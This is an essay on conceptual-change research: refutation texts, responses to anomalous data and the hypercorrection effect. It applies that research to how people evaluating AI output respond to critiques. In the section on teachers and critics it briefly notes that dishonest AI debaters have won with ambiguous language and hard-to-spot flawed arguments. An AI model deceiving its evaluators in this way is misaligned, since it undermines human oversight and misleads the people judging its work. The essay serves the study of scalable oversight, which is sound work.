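# How far explanation can overturn an evaluator's confident misconceptions

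## What has to change when an evaluator is confidently wrong

When people use AI systems for serious work, someone has to evaluate whether the output is right. Increasingly, another AI system or a colleague helps the evaluator by explaining in writing what is wrong with the output. For many errors this explanation is enough, because the evaluator can look at the line in question and see the mistake. But evaluators can recognize some errors only after giving up something they firmly believe. Physics and biology teachers have struggled with this problem for decades, and much of the evidence on it comes from their classrooms.

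Suppose a company wants to know whether a training course raises its employees' pay. An AI system uses payroll records to compare people who took the course with people who did not, holding their current job grade constant, and finds no effect. A second AI system objects that the analysis should not hold current grade constant. If the course works, it works mostly by getting people promoted, so comparing people within the same grade removes the effect the company asked about. The comparison is also biased against the course, since people who reached a grade without it are probably stronger than those who reached the same grade with it. The analyst who has to sign off has been sure since her first statistics class that holding more variables constant always makes a comparison fairer, so she rejects the objection and approves the analysis.

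The objection was correct. The analyst is the *evaluator*, the person (or weaker AI model) who must decide whether an AI system's output is right. She rejected a *critique*, a written or spoken argument that an output contains a particular flaw. Here it is a *deep flaw*, one that no quick check confirms and that an evaluator has to understand to recognise. Rerunning the analysis gives the same numbers, and all the arithmetic is right. She rejected the critique because of a *misconception*, a false belief about the subject matter that she holds and uses, as distinct from a slip or not knowing. The belief is understandable, because holding constant age, schooling and earlier pay, which were all settled before the course began, usually does make the comparison fairer. It misleads her when she applies it to things that the course itself can change, and she has never had to distinguish the two.

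### Gaps, false beliefs and frameworks

How much an explanation has to change depends on what the reader already believes. If the analyst doesn't know that the payroll file leaves out bonuses, she can add that fact to what she knows when the critic mentions it, because it doesn't conflict with anything she believes. Chi (2008), in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, calls this kind of learning enrichment, or gap filling, and reserves the term *conceptual change* for cases in which the new idea conflicts with one the learner already has.

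The mildest conflict concerns a single false belief. Say the analyst thinks that the grade column records each person's grade before the course. The critic contradicts her, she checks the file's documentation, and she corrects her belief. Chi's example is the belief that the heart puts oxygen back into the blood (the lungs do). She reports a study by de Leeuw in which 12 eighth-grade pupils held 31 false beliefs of this sort about the circulatory system, counting only those that appeared in a pupil's answers on more than one occasion. When the text that the pupils then read directly refuted such a belief, they corrected it 71% of the time. Pupils could also revise such beliefs when the text only stated the right fact and didn't mention the wrong one. The study was small, though, and presumably none of the pupils were strongly attached to their beliefs about the heart.

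False beliefs are harder to correct when they fit together. Many students think that blood makes one loop, from the heart to the body and back, with the lungs as just another place that needs oxygen. Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, reports that five of eight students with this picture replaced it with the correct two loops after reading a text and explaining it to themselves as they went. Such a text can fail when a student reads that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and takes this to mean that the blood delivers oxygen there. The student sees no contradiction and keeps the wrong picture. A critique can fail in the same way. The critic writes that the course affects people's grades, and the analyst agrees but concludes that she was right to hold grade constant, since grade obviously matters.

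General competence protects against misconceptions less than one might expect, because a person can know many facts about a subject and still be wrong about the assumption that organises them. Across several studies, Chi found 22 students with the one-loop picture of the circulatory system, and each held between five and 35 correct beliefs about that system.

On Chi's account, the hardest beliefs to change are those that put a thing in the wrong category. Many students think that coldness flows out of ice into the surrounding water. If a teacher denies that ice contains coldness, the student will look for some other substance that flows, because the mistake is treating heat as a substance when it is a process. The student has to realise that the category is wrong and needs to have the right one available. A child who thinks that a whale is a fish can be corrected just by being told, because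 the child already knows about mammals. Someone who lacks the right category has to build it first. Chi offers this as the reason why some misconceptions have survived decades of attempts to correct them. But the explanation is partly a matter of definition, because she proposes that the robust misconceptions are the ones that rest on a category mistake. Their robustness alone therefore can't show that the account is correct.

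A *framework belief* is a general idea on which many particular judgements rest, such as the classic "motion needs a force" or the analyst's principle about controls. A critic can fill a gap in the reader's knowledge just by stating a fact, but to correct a single false belief, the critic has to contradict it and point to evidence the reader will accept. Correcting a framework belief takes much more, because the reader uses that belief to judge the critique. The critic has to show that the principle itself fails, replace it with a usable one (here, asking whether the course could have changed each variable), and preferably explain why the old one worked so often. The analyst also has something to lose, because if the critic is right, some of the reports she approved in earlier years were wrong too.

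### Four conditions for giving up a working idea

The best-known account of how people come to replace a framework belief is an old one. Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, borrowed from philosophers of science, chiefly Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, who had asked when scientists abandon a theory. They proposed four conditions that most such changes meet:

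1. The person is dissatisfied with the existing idea, and believes that smaller repairs won't do.
2. The new idea is intelligible: the person can grasp how the world would look if it were true.
3. It is initially plausible: it looks able to solve the problems of the old idea, and it fits with the rest of what the person knows.
4. It is fruitful: it opens up new questions and applications.

The analyst does not meet the first condition. She has never seen her principle fail, because an analysis it spoils looks like any other. She may not meet the second either, if she can't picture how holding something constant could create an error instead of removing one.

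Posner and colleagues illustrated the conditions with interviews about special relativity, a theory on which two clocks in relative motion can disagree without either being faulty. The students had completed a unit on it in an introductory college course. One of them read a correct derivation of the result, but when the interviewer asked about absolute time, she answered "I can't say that's not true". She then reconciled the result with absolute time by suggesting that clock readings depend on one's frame much as potential energy depends on where one puts the zero. A tutor on the course similarly took the shrinking of moving rods for an effect of perception. The interviewers made no attempt to teach, and the paper gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how many students a well-aimed explanation would have moved. The interviews do show that a person can follow a correct argument and repeat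 it back without changing the old belief.

Posner and colleagues argue that a finding that conflicts with a belief produces dissatisfaction only in someone who sees why it conflicts, thinks the two need reconciling, cares about consistency, and has tried and failed to fit the finding into what they already believe. They thought all four conditions were unlikely to hold at once. They also expected change, when it came, to be gradual, with "many false starts and mistakes, and frequent reversals of direction". An evaluator who spends ten minutes on a critique and then has to give a verdict has little time to change their mind this way.

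### Seven responses to contrary evidence

Someone who keeps a belief despite contrary evidence still has to respond to that evidence somehow. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts cases from the history of science and from classrooms into seven responses, only one of which is to change one's theory. The paper is about responses to data, and a critique is an argument, so applying the list here is an analogy, but a close one. The right-hand column below gives an imagined example of each response from the analyst.

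| Response | Accepts the evidence? | Changes the belief? | The analyst and the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | No | No | She skims the critique and goes on to the next report. |
| Reject it | No | No | "The critic has misread the payroll file." |
| Exclude it | Yes, or no opinion | No | "That is a question for academics. This is a business report." |
| Hold it in abeyance | Yes | No | "There must be an answer to this; the statistics team will find it." |
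| Reinterpret it | Yes | No | "If the course affects grade, holding grade constant matters all the more." |
| Make a peripheral change | Yes | In part | "Grade is a special case. Every other control stays in." |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | She asks of every control whether the course could have changed it. |

Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and found that it held up, but they added a response for people who say they are unsure whether the data are valid. The analyst's version would be "the critic may have a point, I can't tell", which is probably a common thought among reviewers.

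Anyone who measures how well critiques work has some reason to be suspicious of peripheral change. The analyst who treats grade as a special case gives the right verdict on this report, so an experimenter who looked only at the verdict would record a success. But the analyst will then accept the next report without objection, even though it holds constant each person's current department.

The studies that Chinn and Brewer review don't agree on how common each response is. Pickering and Monts studied chemistry undergraduates whose correct laboratory results contradicted what they believed. 45% of the students declared the results wrong, and nearly half of those offered no specific reason. In an experiment of Chinn and Brewer's own, undergraduates read texts on relativity and quantum mechanics. Many understood the theories well enough to answer questions about new cases, but none gave any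 sign of abandoning the beliefs that the theories contradict. By contrast, Burbules and Linn persuaded more than 70% of a group of adolescents, in a single session, that how much water an object displaces depends on its volume and not its weight. On the same topic, Rowell and Dawson persuaded three of 12 people. The results evidently depend on both the topic and the teaching.

Chinn and Brewer attribute much of the spread to entrenchment. An entrenched belief either has a lot of evidence behind it and helps to explain many other things, or serves a personal goal, as the belief that smoking is harmless does for a smoker. It would be circular to call a belief entrenched just because people won't give it up, so in one experiment Chinn and Brewer manipulated entrenchment directly. Some undergraduates read many pieces of evidence for the theory that a meteor killed the dinosaurs, and others read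 only one. The first group was less willing to drop the theory when given contrary data. So people hold on more firmly to a well-supported belief, which is sensible but makes an experienced evaluator harder to correct.

In one of their cases, Johsua and Dupin taught pupils who thought that a light bulb uses up some of the electric current. The teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb and got equal readings, but the pupils said the apparatus was broken. More evidence of the same kind didn't change their minds, because it didn't answer their fair question about why the battery runs down if the current comes back undiminished. They changed their minds once the teacher used an analogy to explain how a battery can lose energy while the current stays the same all the way round. A critic who proves an evaluator wrong may also need to explain whatever the old belief was explaining.

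### Two rates

The *correction rate* is the share of people holding a wrong belief who give it up after an explanation. This rate alone is not enough to score a critique, because critiques also reach people who were right to begin with, and some critiques are mistaken. The score should also include the *harmful reversal rate*, which is the share of people holding a right belief who give it up after an explanation.

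The invented figures in the table below show why one needs both. Of 200 evaluators, 40 start out wrong about an output and 160 start out right. Each reads a critique arguing against their current view. One critic writes forcefully, while the other is cautious and marks what it can't establish.

| | Wrong at the start, corrected (of 40) | Right at the start, reversed (of 160) | Right at the end (of 200) |
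|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Forceful critic | 30 (75%) | 40 (25%) | 150 |
| Cautious critic | 16 (40%) | 8 (5%) | 168 |

The forceful critic has nearly twice the cautious critic's correction rate but leaves the group worse off than no critique would. If *w* is the share of evaluators who start out wrong, *c* the correction rate and *h* the harmful reversal rate, a critique leaves more evaluators right only when *c* × *w* is greater than *h* × (1 − *w*). With one evaluator in five wrong, the correction rate has to be more than four times the harmful reversal rate. Which critic is better also depends on *w*, so comparing them requires at least a rough estimate of how often evaluators hold the relevant misconception. If 120 of the 200 had started out wrong, the forceful critic would have left 150 people right and the cautious one 124.

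### Teachers and critics

Classroom studies seldom report a harmful reversal rate, which is understandable because the teacher is right. A student who has no way to judge the theory of relativity may still accept it because the book or the instructor says it is true. Posner and colleagues count this as accepting it on non-rational grounds. It is a failure of teaching, but the student still ends up with a true belief. Chinn and Brewer cite social psychology research finding that people change their beliefs more when they trust the communicator to be expert and unbiased. They also quote a physicist who thought the first report of X-rays read like a fairy tale until he noticed the author's name and the soundness of the proofs. This kind of trust probably accounts for some of the correction measured in classrooms, but we can't tell how much from the correction rates alone.

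An evaluator can't rely on the critic in that way. The critic may be an AI system with blind spots. It may even be assigned to win whether or not it is right, as in *debate*, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides, and in *consultancy*, where one AI system argues to the judge for a single answer that may be wrong. An evaluator who gave way to every confident explanation would have a perfect correction rate but a very high harmful reversal rate. So the analyst who trusted a principle that had worked well for years over an unknown critic was following a reasonable policy. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller as saying that someone who dismisses all claims of great new discoveries will be right 95% of the time. His figure is a remark, not a measurement, but evaluators whose critics are often wrong face the same kind of odds. The policy fails only when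 the critic is right and the principle is wrong, and the evaluator can't tell those cases from the others.

Irving and Askell (2019) argued early on, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that limits of this kind in human reasoning also limit what debate can achieve. They argued that the open questions about aligning AI systems with human values include questions about human rationality, emotion and bias, which only experiments on people can answer. They also warned that the problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as discussion in ordinary language, and not in toy settings such as video games.

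Their concern still appears in current research plans. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the model under review knows more about the task than the people who rate it. It lists as an open question whether raters with AI assistants tend to ignore the assistance or follow it slavishly. Raters who ignore it will have a low correction rate, and those who follow it will have a high harmful reversal rate whenever the assistant is wrong. AISI also cites earlier OpenAI experiments with human participants, in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

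In an older experiment that Chinn and Brewer discuss, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave undergraduates with firm views on capital punishment a report of research that contradicted those views. The students became less sure of their position. They then read a critique of the research's methods and ended up more convinced of their original view than they had been at the start. Chinn and Brewer think the students couldn't come up with grounds for rejecting the research by themselves, and the critique supplied them. In a debate, the judge can expect an opponent to offer such grounds against an argument whether it is correct or mistaken.

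## Short texts that state and refute a science misconception

In the simplest experiments on correcting misconceptions, people answer some questions, read a correct text of a page or less about the subject, and answer the questions again. Nobody argues the other side. An evaluator's situation will rarely be this easy, so the results give a rough idea of what a short written explanation can achieve in favorable conditions.

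Researchers have mostly used this design to study the *refutation text*, in which the writer states a misconception, says that it is false and explains the correct account. A very short one might go like this:

> Many people think that a metal spoon is colder than a wooden spoon lying in the same drawer. It isn't. After a night in the drawer, both spoons are at room temperature. The metal spoon feels colder because it draws heat out of your fingers much faster than wood does, and you feel your skin cooling. On a day hotter than your skin, the metal spoon would feel hotter than the wooden one, for the same reason.

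Without its first two sentences, this would be an *expository text*, which gives the same correct information but doesn't mention the misconception. Comparing the two kinds of text shows how much it helps to name the old idea and deny it. A drawback of the refutation format is that the writer has to know or guess what the reader believes. The critic of the training-course analysis explained why it was wrong to hold job grade constant, but never mentioned the analyst's general principle about controls. A critic using the refutation format would have started by stating and denying that principle.

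### Six misconceptions before and after reading

Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), compared the two kinds of text on six common misconceptions about basic science. Their 95 undergraduates first judged 12 statements, the six misconceptions and six true statements, as true or false. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (certainty). Each student then read refutation texts on three of the misconceptions, expository texts on the other three, and three filler texts. The texts were 250 to 450 words long, and the refutation and expository versions differed only in whether the first paragraph contained the refutation. The students judged the statements again immediately afterwards and two weeks later, without access to the texts, and never learned their scores. Mason and Geller don't mention any author or authority vouching for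 the texts. Presumably the students, who took part for course credit, trusted them about as much as other course material.

The table shows how many of the students' answers endorsed the misconception.

| | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later | Net fall straight after | Net fall after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% | 40 points (66% of the starting level) | 32 points (52%) |
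| Expository text | 66% | 40% | 45% | 26 points (39%) | 21 points (32%) |

Plain explanation accounted for 26 of the 40 points by which endorsement fell. Naming and denying the misconception added 14 points at first and 11 after two weeks. With both kinds of text, about a fifth of the initial gain was lost by the second test, although the rise in endorsement after expository texts was small enough to be chance. The experiment had no condition in which students read nothing on the topic, so we can't tell how much endorsement would have fallen just from answering the same questions again.

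It is tempting to read the 66% as a correction rate, but it isn't quite one. Some students may have started out right and ended up wrong, and they would partly cancel out the students whom the text corrected. If *w* is again the share who start out wrong, *c* the correction rate and *h* the harmful reversal rate, then

net fall = *c* × *w* − *h* × (1 − *w*).

With *w* at 61% and a net fall of 40 points, the correction rate is 66% only if no student switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If one in ten of the students who were right had switched, the correction rate would have to be 72% to produce the same table. The net figures therefore give a minimum for the correction rate but no information about the harmful reversal rate.

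Guessing also makes the figures harder to interpret. Students who knew nothing about the six topics and guessed at random would have endorsed the misconceptions half the time, so an endorsement rate of 61% probably includes many students who had no firm belief for the text to overturn. The confidence ratings could separate them from the students who really held the misconception, but the paper gives no results for those ratings. Mason and Geller did run an analysis restricted to students who had endorsed a misconception at the start, and found that they were more likely to abandon it after a refutation text than after an expository one, both immediately and two weeks later. They report this as a statistical test, not as a share of students.

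They also don't report how the students answered the six true statements after reading. The right answer about every misconception was "false", so a student who had only become more inclined to answer "false" would have looked better informed. That tendency could explain part of the fall seen with both kinds of text, though not the difference between them, because every student read both.

After each text, the students rated how surprising and how confusing it was. Among students who had endorsed the misconception, each extra point of surprise on the five-point scale nearly tripled the odds of giving it up immediately and nearly doubled the odds of having given it up two weeks later. For example, a student with a 50% chance of giving it up immediately at one level of surprise would have about a 74% chance at the next level. Confusion did not predict revision at either test. Mason and Geller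 had expected it to, because they took confusion as a sign that the old and new ideas conflicted. They suggest that confused readers may have been less able to use the explanation, or that a single question was too crude a measure of confusion.

Refutation texts surprised the students more than expository texts did, but this explains only a small part of why they worked better. Multiplying the paper's coefficients shows that surprise accounts for a little under a fifth of the refutation texts' advantage at the first test and about an eighth at the second. Surprise may also be a by-product of noticing that the text contradicts one's beliefs, since readers are surprised only after they notice this. The result still fits earlier findings, covered in the next section, that people readily correct factual errors they were confident about.

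An evaluator shouldn't take surprise as a sign that a critique is right, because a well-written but mistaken critique could be just as surprising. In this experiment every explanation was correct, so a surprised student who gave up a misconception always moved closer to the truth.

### Why it might help to name the old idea

The leading explanation of the refutation text's advantage is the Knowledge Revision Components framework (KReC), which Kendeou and O'Brien published in 2014. It describes the conditions under which people revise what they know as they read. *A Theory of Knowledge Revision* traces how the framework grew out of a series of experiments. As Schroeder and Kucera summarise it in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (2022), KReC starts from the assumptions that people never erase what is in their long-term memory and that reading can bring stored ideas back to mind.

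1. The opening sentence brings the reader's own belief to mind, along with whatever supports it, such as every metal spoon they have ever picked up.
2. The correct account arrives a few lines later, while the old belief is still active. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, call this co-activation. An expository text can produce it too, but only if the reader happens to think of the old belief unprompted.
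3. With both ideas in working memory, the reader can notice that they conflict, because the two spoons can't be at the same temperature if one of them is colder. The reader now stores the new idea in connection with the old one and not somewhere separate.
4. The explanation gives the new idea causal links. Metal conducts heat quickly, so the finger loses heat, so the spoon feels cold. The same chain explains why hot metal feels hotter than hot wood. Each link is another way for the new idea to come to mind.
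5. The next time the reader picks up a cold spoon, both ideas come to mind and compete. The reader has revised the belief, in the sense Kendeou and O'Brien intend, if the new idea regularly wins.

*From Theory to Practice*, a chapter on designing teaching around the framework, concludes that a correction has to make the right information active enough to compete with the misconception. In terms of the four conditions of Posner and colleagues, the first three steps are meant to produce dissatisfaction with the old idea, and the causal explanation to make the new one intelligible and plausible.

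If this account is right, relapse should be common, because the old idea is still in memory and still has its links. In Mason and Geller's experiment, endorsement rose again by eight points, which fits this account but could also be ordinary forgetting. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* reports three experiments that test the idea more directly. Participants read refutation texts and then other texts written to bring the same misconceptions back to mind. The misconception interfered less with their reading when the second text followed soon after the first, but after a longer gap they could no longer apply the revised knowledge to the new text. A later section describes physics students who state the right law but keep reasoning with the old one, which may be a lasting version of the same problem.

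The fourth step, the explanation, matters most when the flaw is deep, and many researchers consider it essential. In *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* (2019), Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak write that the best refutation texts state explicitly that the misconception is false and that the new idea is true, and give enough support for the new idea, such as a substantial causal explanation.

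*Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain, describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues. Some participants read a common false belief followed only by the words "This statement is false". Others also read a brief explanation, averaging 56 words, and a third group got the denial, the explanation and a picture. The researchers had expected the explanation to help, but the bare denial reduced belief just as much as the longer versions, and its effect lasted about as well when measured one week and one month later. The review calls this finding highly puzzling.

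The result is less puzzling if the participants were taking the researchers' word for it. People with no great stake in a claim about the brain have good reason to stop believing it when a scientist tells them it is false, even if they don't understand why. Many beliefs of this kind are also isolated facts, so an explanation has few related beliefs to revise, and one to three sentences may be too short to establish many causal links anyway. The result therefore doesn't refute Kendeou and O'Brien, but it does mean that deference alone can produce a high correction rate on a questionnaire. An analyst who reads "this analysis is wrong" from a critic she doesn't know has no comparable reason to defer.

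*Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* tested whether stating a misconception adds anything to a correct explanation. Students answered four multiple-choice questions on cardiovascular physiology, covering flow, pressure and resistance. They then had four minutes to read a text on each question, and answered new questions that applied the same ideas to slightly different cases. Half of them read standard texts, which averaged 177 words and gave the right answer with an explanation. The other half read refutation texts, which were the same sort of text with one added sentence stating the misconception. Scores rose from 36% to 59% with the refutation texts and from 34% to 57% with the standard ones, so the added sentence made no difference.

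This is probably because the students in both groups had just committed themselves to an answer. Someone who has chosen one answer and then reads that another is right doesn't need a further sentence to see the conflict. Danielson and colleagues raise this concern about the whole literature, because nearly every study begins with a pretest, which may itself bring the misconception to mind. They describe an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which only some participants took a pretest. The pretest helped, but refutation texts still worked better than expository ones. If co-activation is what matters, a critic can ask the evaluator to write down a verdict and a reason before reading the critique, which produces co-activation without the critic having to guess the evaluator's misconceptions. No experiment described here tested that on evaluators, and people who have put a verdict in writing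 may also want to defend it.

### How large the advantage is

Single experiments on refutation texts go both ways, so it helps to pool them. To do this, researchers convert each result to a common scale. Both of the recent meta-analyses use *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

*g* = (average with refutation text − average with comparison text) ÷ pooled standard deviation, × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)),

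where *N* is the total number of people in the two groups. The last factor corrects a slight exaggeration in small samples, and with 88 people it lowers the result by less than 1%. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.41 means that readers of refutation texts scored about four points higher on average.

A *g* of 0.41 means that a randomly chosen reader of the refutation text would score higher than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 61% of the time, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. With no difference between the texts, the figure would be 50%. For comparison, the additional effect of Mason and Geller's refutation texts was a *g* of roughly 0.39 straight after reading and 0.26 two weeks later, after a standard conversion from odds and an adjustment for slightly different starting levels.

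| | Schroeder and Kucera | Danielson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 33 studies with 44 comparisons | 71 articles with 294 effect sizes |
| People | 3,869 | 10,265 |
| Average *g* (95% confidence interval) | 0.41 (0.30 to 0.51) | 0.37 on scores after reading (0.26 to 0.47); 0.36 on change since the pretest (0.24 to 0.47) |
| Published against unpublished work | Journal articles 0.45, dissertations 0.11 | Published 0.39, unpublished 0.31 (scores after reading) |

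The two averages are close, but they aren't independent, because both teams drew on much of the same literature. Danielson and colleagues searched harder for unpublished work, which made up 18 of their 71 articles. In the few studies that measured belief in the misconception itself, they found that refutation texts reduced it by a similar amount, 0.38 on scores after reading and 0.31 on change in scores.

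Studies that find nothing are less likely to appear in journals, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Schroeder and Kucera checked for this in several ways. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies have suspiciously large effects, showed no sign of it. Trim and fill, a method that estimates which unfavourable results are missing and adds them back in, added ten and lowered the average to 0.28. Schroeder and Kucera conclude that publication bias isn't a substantial concern, but the dissertations deserve more weight than this conclusion gives them. Publication type was the only one of their variables that made a significant difference, and the six comparisons from dissertations, with nearly 800 people in total, averaged a *g* of 0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero. Danielson and colleagues ran Egger's test on each of their outcomes and found no asymmetry.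 Their unpublished studies also had smaller effects, but the difference could have been due to chance. A true average of around 0.3 would fit all of these results.

The effect varies a lot between studies. Five of the 44 comparisons in Schroeder and Kucera's collection favoured the other text, and the effects ranged from −0.40 to 1.18, with positive values favouring the refutation text. They estimate that about 61% of the variation between studies reflects real differences in the effect rather than sampling error. Danielson and colleagues put the variance between studies at 0.11 for correct beliefs after reading. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would be expected to fall, runs from −0.53 to 1.26. Across that range, the chance that a random reader of the refutation text outscores a random reader of the plain text goes from 35% to 81%, so in some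 settings the plain text would probably do better.

Nobody knows what distinguishes those settings. Danielson and colleagues tested 26 possible moderators, or features of a study that might make the effect larger or smaller, including the scientific discipline, whether the topic was publicly controversial, the readers' level of education, the length and coherence of the texts, the country's trust in science, and the delay before the test. None made a significant difference. They infer that the structure of the text produces the effect through something basic, such as working memory, as Kendeou and O'Brien proposed. That explanation is possible, but the inference is weak. As they acknowledge, some categories contained very few studies. For instance, only five studies took place outside North America and Europe. The same pattern would also appear if nobody had measured the moderators that matter.

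One such moderator is how firmly the reader holds the misconception. Schroeder and Kucera planned to examine it but couldn't, because few studies recorded the level of misconceptions, and those that did used different methods. They also found that 37 of the 44 comparisons didn't classify readers by prior knowledge. So a large literature on correcting misconceptions can provide a fairly precise average effect for a mixed group of readers but can't show how that effect changes for a reader who is sure of being right.

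### What the readers were compared with, and what the tests asked

Both meta-analyses compare a refutation text with another text on the same subject. A *g* of 0.41 therefore measures the advantage of one explanation over another, not how many people an explanation corrects. If the comparison text also corrects many readers, as Mason and Geller's did, the figure will understate the effect of an explanation compared with none. The same figure can also result from different mixtures of correction and reversal, because researchers in most of the studies that Danielson and colleagues pooled hadn't screened out readers who were already right.

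A refutation could harm readers who were right at the start. Danielson and colleagues discuss the worry that a text which repeats a misconception in order to deny it will introduce it to people who had never heard of it, or make it more familiar. They find no evidence of widespread backfire, and the overall advantage of refutation texts rules out backfire in most readers. But an average can rise while a minority gets worse, and these averages don't track the initially correct readers separately, so they can't show how many got worse.

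Schroeder and Kucera included only studies that tested factual information and left out measures of belief or opinion, so a student could score well by remembering what the text claimed without accepting it. Danielson and colleagues did analyse beliefs, but 237 of their effect sizes concern the correct idea and only 15 the misconception. People can accept the correct idea and keep the misconception. For example, they may agree that a metal spoon and a wooden spoon are both at room temperature, yet choose the wooden one because they think it is warmer.

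Often the test item is the statement that the text contradicted, so the reader only has to recognise it. There is little evidence that such tests exaggerate the benefit. In Schroeder and Kucera's data, the average effect was 0.59 on true-false tests and 0.40 on open-ended ones, but there were only four true-false comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Danielson and colleagues predicted larger effects on open-ended questions but found no reliable difference. Two more recent studies suggest that simple tests may miss part of the benefit. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, the kind of text made no difference to true-false answers, but readers of refutation texts wrote better explanations. In *Roles of Grain Size and Emotions in Conceptual Change*, an April 2026 conference paper on climate science, adding a refutation, an analogy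 or both to a plain text improved the depth of people's explanations, while the immediate gains in knowledge were about the same.

An evaluator needs to do more than either kind of test requires. Suppose the reader of the spoon text is asked whether an ice cube wrapped in a woollen coat will melt faster or slower than a bare one. It will melt slower, because the wool slows the flow of heat into the ice. A reader who has memorised the fact about spoons may well answer "faster", because they think of coats as warm. Reviewing an analysis is usually similar, because the flaw appears in a case the critic's explanation didn't cover. Danielson and colleagues make a related distinction between correcting a misconception and restructuring the knowledge around it. In their example, someone can stop believing that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility without changing how they think about viruses or fertility.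 They add that most researchers on conceptual change expect deeply rooted ideas to need longer and more interactive teaching than a single text. Their analysis couldn't test that, because it left out studies with interactive instruction.

The research also covers few topics. In a 2021 critical review, Zengilowski and colleagues found that most studies used a single topic and a single set of texts. According to Danielson and colleagues, six subjects (Newtonian physics, genetically modified foods, evolution, energy, the seasons and vaccines) accounted for nearly half of the articles in that review. Mason and Geller used six topics, partly in response to this criticism, and found no significant difference between the topics in how much the refutation helped, though their sample was small for detecting one.

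Zengilowski and colleagues also questioned how long the changes last, and the findings appear to conflict. Mason and Geller cite four studies in which the benefit persisted and three in which people went back to believing the misconception about as often as before. Danielson and colleagues describe how Paynter and colleagues tried to correct myths about autism among teachers, speech pathologists and others who work in the area. The correction worked at first, but its effect faded, even among the participants who knew most about autism. Yet in Schroeder and Kucera's meta-analysis, the effect was as large after one to four weeks (0.43) as on the same day (0.39), and two comparisons with tests more than a month later averaged 0.56. Danielson and colleagues also found that the delay made no difference.

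Differences in topic, test and delay probably explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also measure two different things. A meta-analysis comparing refutation texts with other texts measures the gap between two groups of readers, which can stay the same while both groups drift back towards the misconception. In Mason and Geller's experiment, the gap shrank only from 19 points to 16 over two weeks, so the effect looks durable. But endorsement of the misconception among readers of refutation texts rose from 21% to 29% in that time, which looks like the start of a relapse. The level of endorsement is the relevant figure for judging whether last month's explanation still protects an evaluator from approving the same mistake.

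Mason and Geller think repeated exposure might slow the decline. Their students read each explanation once and probably didn't think about the topics again before the second test. An evaluator who reviews similar work every week would encounter the same issue more often, but would also have more chances to use the old idea.

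## Factual errors held with high confidence

The studies of refutation texts seldom recorded how sure readers were of their misconceptions. Memory researchers do record this, usually in experiments with general-knowledge questions. Their main finding, which surprised them, is that people correct their confident errors more often than their unsure ones after seeing the right answer. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. Suppose someone is certain that the capital of Scotland is Glasgow and guesses, with no confidence, that the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty. After seeing the right answers, Edinburgh and Astana, they are more likely to get Scotland right than Kazakhstan on a later test.

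### Confidence, feedback and a second test

In 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe, two psychologists at Columbia University, found that people were more likely to correct a wrong answer if they had been confident in it. They had expected the opposite, because the answer someone is surest of is usually the one that comes to mind most easily, and a strong memory should make it harder to learn a competing one. Participants answered questions such as what poison Socrates took at his execution, rated their confidence in each answer, and saw the right answer after each error. About five minutes later they faced some of the questions again, wrote down three possible answers to each and marked the one they thought correct.

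To measure the effect, researchers in this field use a correlation called *gamma*. They take every pair of a person's errors in which the person was surer of one than of the other and later corrected only one of them. Then

γ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs in which the person corrected the more confident error and *D* the number in which they corrected the less confident one. If confidence made no difference, gamma would be zero. Butterfield and Metcalfe got an average of 0.36, which means that the more confident error was the corrected one in about 68 pairs out of 100.

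The table shows correction rates from data they presented at a conference the same year and from two later experiments in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006). In the later experiments, Columbia undergraduates saw each right answer for only 1.5 seconds.

| Confidence in the wrong answer | 2001 data | 2006, first experiment | 2006, second experiment |
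|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| Medium | 81% | 76% | 71% |
| High | 87% | 82% | 77% |

People corrected confident errors more often than less confident ones, by 26 points in the first data set, which included only 23 people, and by nine or ten points in the later experiments. They corrected most of their errors at every level of confidence, so the more important result is probably that confidence didn't make errors harder to correct.

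People often still remembered their original errors, though. In the 2001 data, they included the original error among their three answers on the second test 77% of the time if they had been highly confident in it, and 51% of the time if they had not. When they gave both the right answer and the old error, they nearly always marked the right one.

### Surprise and prior knowledge

One explanation is that people pay more attention to an answer that surprises them. Butterfield and Metcalfe tested this in a 2006 study by having participants press a key whenever they heard a faint tone, and playing some of the tones while the right answer was on the screen. Participants missed more tones when the answer contradicted something they had been sure of. They also missed more when a low-confidence guess turned out to be right, as one would expect if surprise distracted them. They were more likely to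 correct an error later if they had missed the tone played during its correction.

Other evidence supports this. Fazio and Marsh (2009), in *Surprising feedback improves later memory*, found that people were more likely to remember what the feedback had looked like, including the colour of its lettering, after a confident error. Butterfield and Mangels recorded brain activity and found that a response associated with novelty, which occurred about a third of a second after the feedback, was larger for confident errors and predicted which errors people would correct. In Mason and Geller's experiment with refutation texts, surprised readers were more likely to give up a misconception.

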